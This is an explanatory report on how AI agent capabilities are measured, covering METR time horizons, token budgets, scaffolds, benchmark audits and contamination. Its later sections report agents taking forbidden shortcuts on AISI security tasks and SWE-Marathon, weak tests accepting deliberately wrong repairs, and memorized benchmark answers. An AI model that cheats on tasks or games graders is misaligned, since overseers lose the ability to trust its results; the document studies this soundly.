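METR's standard analysis treats the length of each task as known, but another group of programmers would have produced different times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to see how much this matters. It accounted for the small number of human attempts, the people who failed, and the tasks that nobody completed.

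The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were less certain. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could really be about 5 or 28 hours.

The trend is stable because a constant error in task times doesn't affect it. If METR's contractors were all twice as slow as a typical expert, every task would be half as long as METR thinks and every horizon would halve, but the doubling time would stay the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the trend.

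ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have used stronger people on harder tasks, but could not test this. The times for hard tasks would then be too short relative to those for easy tasks. METR would have underestimated the horizons of recent models more than those of older ones, so progress would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

Other known errors bias the horizons in opposite directions. Accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful attempts alone understate the difficulty of a task that some skilled people failed. Random error in the task lengths inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Alexander Barry, in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), estimated that correcting for it might reduce these models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not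 rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

Random error does this by making the fitted curve too flat. If an agent succeeds on 70% of three-hour tasks and the slope is 0.6, its 50% horizon is 8.0 hours. If errors flatten the slope to 0.5, the 50% horizon rises to 9.7 hours, while the 80% horizon falls from 97 minutes to 85. Barry's estimates have the same pattern, with the true 80% horizons perhaps 20% higher than the published ones.

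These corrections come from separate analyses and may overlap, so one can't simply add them together. A published horizon is best treated as accurate to within a factor of about two, and less accurate near the top of the suite. Kwa similarly wrote in January that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

METR also thinks its times are probably too long because its contractors have never seen the code before, whereas professionals usually know their projects well. It therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who maintains the library's loan program might fix it in an afternoon, even if a newcomer needs two days. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would have an even chance of completing the fix, which would save the newcomer two days but the maintainer only an afternoon.

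### Whether a doubling always means the same

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models, using METR's data from suite 1.1. They replaced the logarithm in the formula with a flexible curve *f*:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = a − b f(log₂ t)

where *a* is the ability of a particular model, while *b* and *f* are the same for all models. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. If *f* is a straight line, this is METR's formula with a common slope. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve built from joined pieces, which can bend wherever the data require it but can never slope downwards.

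The fitted curve is close to a straight line for most task lengths but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that range, longer tasks were barely harder for agents than shorter ones. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

A more flexible curve always fits existing data at least as well as a straight line, so Nguyen and Fithian tested their versions on tasks they hadn't used for fitting. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each curve on four groups and predicted the results on the fifth. Their second version also estimates each task's difficulty separately and accounts for the tendency of an agent's repeated runs to end the same way. Both versions were more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures.

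The improvement came mostly from models of the GPT-4 period, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the straight and curved versions almost coincide, so the reanalysis barely changes recent horizons. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their result mainly affects conclusions drawn from the early part of the chart.

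They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR may in effect have been measuring general ability on its tasks and labelling it in hours. If so, the ranking of models would still hold, but the term "time horizon" and figures such as "12 hours" would be less literal than they sound.

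The November update makes the shape of the relationship between task difficulty and human time matter more in practice. Suite 1.1 had tasks of up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the nearly straight relationship must continue for longer tasks. If difficulty levels off again at some greater length, a modest improvement in the models could raise horizons sharply. Horizons could also grow more slowly while models kept improving, if difficulty rises steeply. They recommend that testers publish a plot of task difficulty against human time whenever they add longer tasks.

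Lewis (2026) raises a broader objection in *General capability*. Calling one model a big advance and another a small one requires a scale on which each unit is always the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius is for heat. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability, including human time, has this property. The objection applies to claims such as "AI has become ten times more capable", but has less force against the narrower claim that a model now completes half of a certain set of ten-hour tasks.

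### Training towards the tasks

A developer could also raise its model's horizon by training it on similar tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, points out that most tasks that take between one minute and 16 hours come from HCAST, a collection with a short public description of each task. Between about 1.5 and 3.5 hours, the chart relied on only 14 tasks, mostly capture-the-flag puzzles and machine-learning exercises. A company could produce training data for these skills or buy it from a supplier.

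Solving a few more tasks can change the measured horizon a lot. Suppose an agent solves seven of 14 three-hour tasks, and extra training raises this to nine. If METR fitted a curve with a slope of 0.6 to those tasks alone, the horizon would rise from 3 to 5.9 hours, which was seven months of progress on the original trend. METR's real fit also uses shorter and longer tasks, so the effect would be smaller unless the training helped on those too.

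The post doesn't show that any company trained its models to do well on the chart. Companies have good commercial reasons to improve their models at security and machine learning, and gains in those areas are real, but the horizon would then overstate a model's progress on other work. METR keeps its tasks private and requires any company that hosts an open-source model for a test not to store the data. This protects the exact tasks and answers, but it can't stop a developer from training on similar ones.

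METR itself has raised this possibility for MirrorCode, where agents rebuild programs that would take people weeks. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* quotes the two reasons METR suggests for agents doing better on MirrorCode than on suite 1.1. MirrorCode tasks have a precise specification that an agent can check its work against, and AI companies may already be training on similar tasks. Either would mean human time alone is a poor guide to what an agent can do.

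METR applied the method to benchmarks from other fields in 2025 and found similar exponential growth, although the horizons varied widely. This offers some reassurance, because training aimed at 14 tasks could hardly have produced growth on those benchmarks too. But the method doesn't work everywhere. METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25. At a slope of 0.25, an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would have an 80% horizon of only 13 minutes, so its horizon would be a poor guide to which tasks it could do. Nguyen and Fithian report that human time was a poor predictor for tasks about understanding videos, and that other researchers found the same for a broad range of paid work.

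Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. They are self-contained, have clear instructions and don't require the agent to deal with other people. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that no model had scored above 30% on the messier half of the original tasks. The models in that test are now far out of date, but METR accepts the general point, having found that agents did worse on messier tasks and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. METR says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could do a professional's ordinary day of work.

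## Experiments that change the test conditions

AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt lowers the horizons it reports. Measuring by how much requires running the same models on the same tasks with a larger limit. Several groups have run similar experiments, changing the token budget, the scaffold, the number of answers an agent may submit, or whether the agent learns that an answer was wrong.

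The broadest of these experiments comes from AISI and is reported in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026). Inference compute is the computing a model uses while it works on a task, usually counted in tokens. The researchers tested three successive Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, 86 from Terminal-Bench 2.0, and 212 from three benchmarks of mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model tried each task ten times, five with feedback on correctness and five without, for about 24,000 attempts in total.

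All attempts used the same simple scaffold. When the accumulated record passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. The agent could keep working after submitting an answer, up to 999 submissions, but an attempt ended early if the agent kept submitting the same answer.

The researchers noted how many tokens each attempt had used when it first reached its best score. One set of runs therefore gives a score for every budget *t* up to the limit:

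S(t) = (1/N) × (sum of s_i over all attempts with κ_i ≤ t)

Here *N* is the number of attempts, s_i is the best score of attempt *i*, and κ_i is the number of tokens it had used when it reached that score. Suppose five agents attempt the library task. Three succeed, after 2, 6 and 15 million tokens, and two never do. The score is 20% at a budget of 5 million tokens, 40% at 10 million and 60% at 20 million. AISI argues in a later post about this research, *More compute, more capability*, that a model's capability is the whole curve of score against token budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score is only a lower bound.

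Long runs may underestimate how well agents would score on small budgets. In a note on measuring score against spending, METR points out that people plan differently for a day's work than for a week's, and that agents may too. An agent that knew it had only 5 million tokens might hurry and score higher than a long run does after its first 5 million. METR says it is unclear how large this effect is.

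### Larger budgets for coding tasks

Published tests of the two coding benchmarks limit time or the number of turns, so McFadyen and colleagues converted those limits into tokens.

| | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual limits, converted to tokens | 0.5 to 16 million | 0.9 to 7.3 million |
| Limit in the experiment | 30 million | 10 million |
| Gain from the larger budget | 0.3 points | 1.3 points |
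| Gain from further submissions, without feedback | 12.7 points | 8.4 points |
| Gain from further submissions, with feedback | 16.0 points | 12.4 points |

The extra budget seems to have made almost no difference. However, AISI reported in a later post that raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%. It did not specify whether this was a relative increase or a rise in percentage points.

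The two findings are compatible because they measure improvement from different token budgets. The gains of 0.3 and 1.3 points start from the top of the usual range, where the agents had already solved most of the tasks they would solve. A budget of 1 million tokens is near the bottom of that range, and most of the improvement comes in between. A tester would therefore miss much of the improvement with a limit of 1 million tokens but very little with a limit of 16 million.

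For Terminal-Bench 2.0, the larger figure is probably more relevant. Its longest time limit is 3.3 hours, which corresponds to 7.3 million tokens, but the median limit is 15 minutes. Going from 7.3 to 10 million tokens is also a small increase. If the gain continued at the same rate, a tenfold increase would add about nine points on Terminal-Bench and about one on SWE-bench Pro. All six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench when the budget ran out.

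In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) changed the time limits of Terminal-Bench 2.1. With the standard limits, more than half of all failed attempts had run out of time. The share ranged from 18% in Google's scaffold, Gemini CLI, to 68% in Claude Code. The researchers then gave some agents up to 32 times as long, which extends a 15-minute limit to eight hours. Terminal-Bench 4.0 now sets an eight-hour limit for every task. Few attempts still ran out of time, except with small models, so most of the remaining failures had another cause. Buchanan and colleagues call any fixed budget "an arbitrary operating point".

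A time limit can also change which tasks look hard. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write tasks that must be neither too easy nor too difficult for another model. Kimi K3's average score was 0.184 with a 45-minute limit and 0.541 with 180 minutes. The ranking of the three task groups also changed, and a different group scored highest at the longer limit. An agent can learn how hard its draft task is only by running the other model on it, and 45 minutes left little time to do that and adjust the draft.

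### Further submissions and feedback

Allowing an agent to submit again added 14.4 points on SWE-bench Pro and 10.4 on Terminal-Bench, averaged over attempts with and without feedback. Comparing these gains with the much smaller ones from a larger budget is uneven, because the submission gains are measured from the agent's first answer and the budget gains from a limit that was already generous. Agents also spend part of their budget on submitting again.

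Under the scoring rule, an attempt counted as solved if any of its submissions was correct, even if the agent could not tell which one. This resembles pass@k within a single attempt. A user would normally receive only the last submission. Counting only that submission did not change the scores on SWE-bench Pro, because models that reached a correct answer kept it, but it lowered the scores on most of the other benchmarks.

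In the feedback condition, the agent learned after each submission whether it was correct, and the attempt ended at the first correct one. Feedback clearly raised success on SWE-bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, the difference could have been due to chance, but with feedback agents got most of the benefit of resubmitting within five submissions instead of 14. The effect was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions where an agent can't run its answer to see whether it works. Further submissions there added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without.

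McFadyen and colleagues consider this feedback most realistic where an outside check already exists, as when a program can run the agent's code. That argument is only partly convincing for hidden tests. Suppose the library agent passes every visible test and submits its work. If it is told that the work is wrong, it has evidence that the visible tests missed something, and it may go on to find that two desks still overwrite each other's loans. At a real library, the agent would probably stop after passing the visible tests, and the staff would find the fault later. A score with feedback therefore describes an agent working with a reliable checker, and is likely to overstate what an unattended agent would deliver.

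In security work, by contrast, an attacker who tries to open a protected file finds out at once whether it worked. AISI's security data all come from attempts with feedback, which seems realistic for attacks. It is less realistic for repairs, because a defender may never learn that a fix was incomplete.

Agents also get feedback by running their code. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared ways of spending the same number of tokens on 15 hard coding tasks with Claude Sonnet 4, a much older model. With 5,000 tokens, an agent that tested and repaired its work solved 93% of the tasks. An agent that made several separate attempts and kept the best solved 78%, and one that reasoned without testing solved 73%. With only 1,000 tokens, separate attempts did best. The study is tiny, but its results fit AISI's observation that extra compute helps most where agents can check their work.

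McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten short ones, using the same total token budget. On Terminal-Bench, a single attempt with 10 million tokens succeeded 65.7% of the time, while at least one of ten attempts with 1 million tokens each succeeded 72.0% of the time. On SWE-bench Pro, the figures were 67.3% and 70.1%. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and Opus 4.6 did worse on Terminal-Bench with ten short attempts than with one long one. As with any pass@k score, the advantage depends on being able to recognise the successful attempt.

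### Security tasks at larger budgets

Extra tokens helped more on security tests. AISI and Irregular reported the first results in March 2026, in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Models released from November 2025 onwards could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally allowed. About 8% of AISI's tasks needed more than 10 million tokens before any attempt succeeded, and some needed close to 50 million.

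McFadyen and colleagues later used AISI's results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and for five models on a simulated network called "The Last Ones". All ten were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens. On the simulated network, the oldest model, Sonnet 4.5, levelled off, probably because it got stuck early. The newest, Mythos Preview, also levelled off, probably because it had already completed most of the steps. No model completed the whole attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test with a limit of 10 million would have shown only partial progress.

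A token budget that cuts off long tasks also shortens the estimated time horizon. AISI put the 80% horizon of the strongest models at about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The second figure is much less certain because the suite's longest tasks take an expert up to 12 hours, so the estimate lies outside the tested range and depends on the shape of the fitted curve. The results are good evidence that the smaller budget leads to a large underestimate of the models' ability, but the horizon with the larger budget could plausibly be 10 or 20 hours instead of 14.

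For models released over the previous year, AISI's estimated trend in horizons was also about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons at the small budget doubled every 4.7 months (AISI's February estimate, which covers a somewhat longer period), they would double about every 2.9 months at the large budget.

Long tasks need more tokens, which partly explains the change. For 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own security tasks, AISI found the cheapest successful attempt by any model and compared it with the time a person needs:

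tokens needed ∝ (human time)^a, with *a* between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token budget runs out first on the longest tasks, which newer models have begun to solve. The relationship has a lot of scatter, and the data exclude tasks that no model solved.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher by solving tasks that older models couldn't, solving the same tasks more often, or using fewer tokens to solve them, so that it finishes before the budget runs out. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, reliability and efficiency. A task is within a model's reach if at least two separate attempts succeed, which excludes most lucky guesses. Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed on tasks within reach, and efficiency is the number of tokens the model writes before it solves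 them.

If an old model never completes the library task and its successor completes it in two of five attempts, reach has improved. If the next model completes it in four of five, reliability has improved, and if that model also writes half as much, efficiency has improved too.

The researchers estimated how each quantity changed with a model's release date, for a task of average difficulty. The table uses their estimates to show the change from the oldest model to the newest.

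| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Tokens written per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's capture-the-flag tasks | +48.8 points | +21.8 points | −75% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +24.8 points | +14.6 points | −33% |
| SWE-bench Pro | +3.5 points | +10.2 points | −19% |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that reach and reliability account for most of the progress across all their benchmarks, because newer models were not clearly more efficient on mathematics or expert questions. This conclusion understates the efficiency gain in security, where the newest model wrote about a quarter as much as the oldest to solve a typical task.

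Better efficiency helps most when the budget is small, whereas extra reach may not show until the budget is large. On SWE-bench Pro, progress came mostly from reliability, so the newest models' gains were mainly in solving more consistently the tasks that older ones could already solve. Averages also hide some regressions, as AISI says newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

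### Changing the scaffold

All of these results come from a single scaffold, and a better one might have raised the scores. Published comparisons suggest that the choice of scaffold affects scores a great deal. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in Scale's standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. But Scale's tests also limit the number of turns, so part of the gap may come from that limit, and part may be due to chance.

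In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three scaffolds, then repeated many of the runs unchanged to separate the scaffold's effect from chance. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a typical rerun changed the result on 13% of the tasks, the same share as a typical change of scaffold. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in a minimal scaffold with a single tool, and 38 in the open-source OpenCode.

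Liu and Han did find a few larger effects. On the easier tasks, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds with one Qwen model, apparently because it didn't continue answers that had hit a length limit. On the hard tasks, it scored 14 points higher than the minimal scaffold with a DeepSeek model. Testing OpenCode with only one of these models would have led to the wrong conclusion about it.

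METR's horizons also seem to depend little on the scaffold. In February, METR (2026) used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 to test whether its general-purpose scaffolds put models at a disadvantage, as people had suggested, compared with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned to their own models. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in about half of the samples (50.7%), and Codex did so in 14.5%.

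This may be because Anthropic and OpenAI designed these products for use with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more work, although there was no user to reply. METR also checked whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, but raising its budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the horizon. Gains on SWE-bench Pro were similarly small above 16 million tokens. METR's versions of the two products were somewhat rough, and both models are now several generations old.

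The scaffold affects token use much more clearly than success rates. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a related benchmark. For a given model, success rates differed by at most eight points, but one scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found a smaller difference for Kimi K3, which needed 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. The scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in whether attempts succeeded, while the choice of task explained 32%.

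Efficiency affects scores when limits are tight. With standard time limits, Buchanan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminal-Bench's own scaffold. Most of the gap disappeared with more time, so Codex's advantage was mainly speed. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, more time reduced the gap from 30 points to five.

In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Sydney Lewis (2026) gave the model eight minutes per attempt and let it see only about 20,000 tokens at once. When the scaffold shortened old results and responded to repeated or stalled work, the model solved 72 of 169 tasks, up from 43. Results under limits like these depend heavily on the scaffold. With generous limits, the choice of scaffold seems to affect success much less, but Liu and Han found exceptions, so it is still worth checking.

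### Choosing a budget

Testing with a small fixed token budget costs less. It also makes models easier to compare and keeps a suite from becoming too easy, which is why AISI kept its limit of 2.5 million tokens. According to METR's note, a single score is enough if performance levels off early.

Comparing old and new models can be unfair even when their token budgets are equal. If a new model keeps improving up to 50 million tokens and an old one stops improving at 5 million, a test limited to 2.5 million won't show most of the difference between them. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing model generations at equal budgets across a wide range.

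The right budget also depends on the question. A government that wants to know what a well-funded attacker could do needs results at large budgets, while results at small budgets are more informative about people with little money. One long run provides both, although METR's caution about agents that know their budget still applies. The strongest objection to large budgets is therefore their cost.

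That cost is modest for security puzzles. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and always less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600 per model.

Raising the token budget much further soon becomes expensive, because each doubling adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which is 25 times the budget. At the same rate, the next 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens, or about $250 per attempt.

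Irregular proposes choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. For example, a tester might make 20 attempts at each of three budgets. With the smallest, attempts cost $1 each and one succeeds, so the cost per success is $20. With the middle budget, attempts cost $4 each and eight succeed, so it falls to $10. With the largest, attempts cost $10 each and nine succeed, so it rises to about $22. The middle budget is the best value, but a tester looking for the limits of the model would still want to know that the largest budget produced one more success.

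Another approach is to compare the agent's spending with a person's. METR (2026), in *Expenditure Horizon*, defines a measure for problems with no natural end, such as making a program faster:

expenditure horizon = the largest sum *x* for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

where s_A(x) is the agent's result after spending *x* dollars and s_H(x) is a person's result for the same money. Agents usually do better with small sums and people with large ones, and the horizon is where the person catches up. METR applied the measure to NanoGPT, a public effort to train a small language model faster. According to The Decoder, the best horizons were in the low thousands of dollars, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human work on the problem. The newest models in that test were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so current models may do considerably better. The measure also stops working once an agent beats people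 at every level of spending.

Readers need to know what budget the testers chose. McFadyen and colleagues looked at how the benchmarks in their study had been run in 61 publications, including developers' reports, papers and leaderboards. Of these, 42 reported no token limit, 47 reported no time limit, and 28 didn't report how many answers an agent could submit. Readers often can't tell whether a low score in those publications reflects the model's ability or the tester's limits.

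## Audits of tasks, graders and transcripts

A low score can also come from a broken task, such as one whose hidden tests reject a correct repair. Other flaws raise scores, such as tests too weak to detect a bad repair or a task whose answer the model has already seen. Auditors look for these problems by rereading tasks, rerunning graders and reading transcripts of past attempts. They have found serious flaws in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

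### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified came out of an audit in which OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three reviewers per task. OpenAI published 500 of the tasks in August 2024. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) notes that 93 developers took part and that the review discarded 68.3% of the tasks. By early 2026, progress on the benchmark had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

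OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

The auditors found problems in 59.4% of the 138 tasks they examined, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. The 59.4% figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because the auditors deliberately chose tasks that o3 often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for failing. They didn't examine the other 362 tasks, so 16% is a minimum. Those tasks probably have fewer unfair tests, since o3 usually passed them, but they could easily have more tests that are too weak.

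About 49 of the flawed tasks had tests that were too narrow: they accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one task, the agent must make a diagram tool read the type hints in Python code. The tests call a function named `get_annotation`, which is not in the task description. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check anything.

Another 26 tasks had tests that checked behaviour the description didn't ask for. One of these comes from the mathematics library SymPy, where a programmer had fixed three problems in one function with a single change. The task describes one of the problems, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI often saw models fix the described problem but fail the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

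If no correct solution could pass the tests for those 82 tasks, the highest score an agent could reach without cheating would be 83.6%, and the best model was already at 80.9%. This limit is approximate because OpenAI describes the tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, and an agent may happen to choose the expected function name. But most of the apparent room for improvement was probably due to flaws in the tests.

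OpenAI's sample was poorly suited to finding the opposite error, tests that accept wrong repairs, because models tend to pass tasks with such tests. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a model write deliberately wrong repairs for 49 tasks. The official tests accepted at least one wrong repair in 14 of them (29%). An earlier audit cited by Zhang and colleagues had found only 26 such tasks in the full set of 500. A deliberate search for weak tests will find more of them than ordinary use does.

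To see whether the weak tests affected real scores, Rajan compared the results of 134 models and agents that had been run on the benchmark. They scored 14 percentage points higher on the 14 tasks with weak tests than on the other 35, after an adjustment for human reviewers' difficulty ratings. Without the adjustment, the gap was 26 points. The published 95% interval for the adjusted gap, 11.8 to 16.5 points, is too narrow because all 134 attempted the same 49 tasks. The 14 tasks come from only two software projects and may be easier in ways that the ratings did not reflect.

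### Evidence of contamination

OpenAI's other reason for abandoning the benchmark was contamination. OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option that the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the option and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

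OpenAI then had GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a chat version of GPT-5.2 about every task, over 15 turns, to find out what they had memorized. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints. OpenAI's published examples show that contamination occurred but not how common it was.

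In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), human experts compared what each model recalled with the hidden solution. They found clear signs of leakage in more than 65% of tasks for every model tested. In more than 18% of tasks, the model could recall actual content from the repair or the tests.

The 18% figure is stronger evidence than the larger one, which appears to include cases where a model named only the right file or function, something a good programmer can often guess. Rajan cites an earlier study in which models picked the right file from the description alone 76% of the time on SWE-bench and 53% of the time on other projects. The 23-point gap suggests that the models remembered some of SWE-bench, but guesswork was enough more than half the time on the other projects.

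It is much harder to estimate how far contamination raised the scores. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 of those near-impossible tasks from memory, memorization would account for 6.2 points of its score. It may also have memorized solutions to ordinary tasks, but it could have solved many of those without them.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and asked other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. When it questioned models about that benchmark's tasks, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete reference fix.

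### Three audits of SWE-bench Pro

The recommendation lasted five months. In May, the company Datacurve published an audit of SWE-bench Pro's graders, reporting 8% false positives (wrong solutions that the grader accepts) and 25% false negatives (correct solutions that it rejects). VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* gives the figures as 8.5% and 24%. It reports that Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and used a language model to judge whether each solution worked.

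The percentages appear to be shares of all attempts, so the grader and the judge disagreed about roughly a third of them. VentureBeat instead describes them as the share of wrong solutions accepted and the share of correct solutions rejected. For an agent that passes 40% of its attempts, the first interpretation gives a true success rate of 55.5% (40 − 8.5 + 24), while VentureBeat's gives 47%. Under the first interpretation, the grader would have rejected 43% of the agent's correct solutions, and about one in five of its passes would be wrong.

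Datacurve has an interest in the result, because it published the figures to introduce its own benchmark, DeepSWE, whose error rates its audit put at 0.3% and 1.1%. The sample of 30 tasks is also small, and a lenient judge would make the official grader look too strict. Two larger audits have since confirmed that SWE-bench Pro had serious problems, although neither measured error rates the way Datacurve did.

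OpenAI published the first of these audits, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July. An automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the total) to be broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 broken tasks (34.1%). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose text asks for one space where the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

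OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. It has a stake too, because other people rank its models on this benchmark, but the engineers it hired found more broken tasks than its own agents did. The true number of broken tasks may be higher, since nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks in the same detail.

Models can still pass some broken tasks. By the agents' count, about 4% of the benchmark had tests that were too weak, which leaves about 23% with flaws that could make a correct solution fail. If those tasks were all impossible, no model could score above 77%, but the best model had scored 80.3%. It must have passed some of them by luck, by guessing what the original programmers had done, or by knowing the answer.

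Scale AI and Reflection AI released a repaired version of Scale AI's benchmark in October. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that the two companies repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. In the last round of audits, 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task. When an engineer rewrote an instruction, a second engineer who had never seen the original solution had to solve the task from the new text. The engineers discarded tasks whose tests were at fault rather than changing the tests to match the instructions.

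| Audit in 2026 | What it examined | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datacurve, May | Attempts at 30 random tasks | A language model | Grader wrong in about a third of attempts |
| OpenAI, July | 286 flagged tasks out of 731 | AI agents and a researcher | 27.4% of tasks broken |
| OpenAI, July | The same 286 tasks | Five engineers per task | 34.1% of tasks broken |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, October | All 731 tasks | Automated audits and engineers | 66% of tasks repaired or removed |

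The 66% may overstate the share of broken tasks, because for 223 tasks the only individual change was to the files that control grading, and many of these may have produced correct grades most of the time. But the direction of the errors agrees with Datacurve's finding. Of the 480 tasks repaired or removed, 403 had a kind of defect that makes correct solutions fail, while 56 gave away part of the answer or had weak tests.

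After the repairs, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 99.1% and GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9%. To repair one task, the engineers only had to state how a program's name should appear when the program doesn't supply one. All five systems in the comparison then solved that task, which no configuration had solved before.

Removing tasks that models fail always raises their scores, but this can't explain most of the result. Opus 5 solved 638 of the tasks that were kept, so even if it had failed all 89 discarded ones, it would have scored 87% on the full set. The models may also have remembered some of the fixes, which were public before their training ended. With that reservation, most of the difficulty that SWE-bench Pro still seemed to pose for the strongest models came from flaws in the benchmark.

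Flawed tasks account for a larger share of failures as models improve. If no correct solution can pass ten of a benchmark's 100 tasks, those ten account for one in eight failures by a model that solves 20 tasks and half the failures by a model that solves 80. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of a benchmark on reproducing scientific results, found some of the benchmark's grading errors and shortcuts only after agents had begun to score near the top. Buchanan and colleagues use the term "benchmark maintenance debt" for the defects that build up in a benchmark until someone repairs or removes the affected tasks. Some defects appear when a website or software package that a task depends on changes, even if nobody edits the task itself.

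### How often agents take forbidden shortcuts

A grader normally checks only the finished work, so it may miss rule-breaking that the transcript can reveal. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as any action outside a task's scope, or against its explicit rules, that an agent takes to reach the goal by an unintended route. The label doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

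In July 2026, AISI used a language model to check the transcripts of five models on its security tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates in the second column below. The third column comes from SWE-Marathon, where Desai and colleagues also used a language model to help review all 1,300 attempts. They found shortcuts in 13.8% of attempts, an average over very different models.

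| Model | AISI's security tasks: tried a shortcut | SWE-Marathon: submitted a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | not tested |
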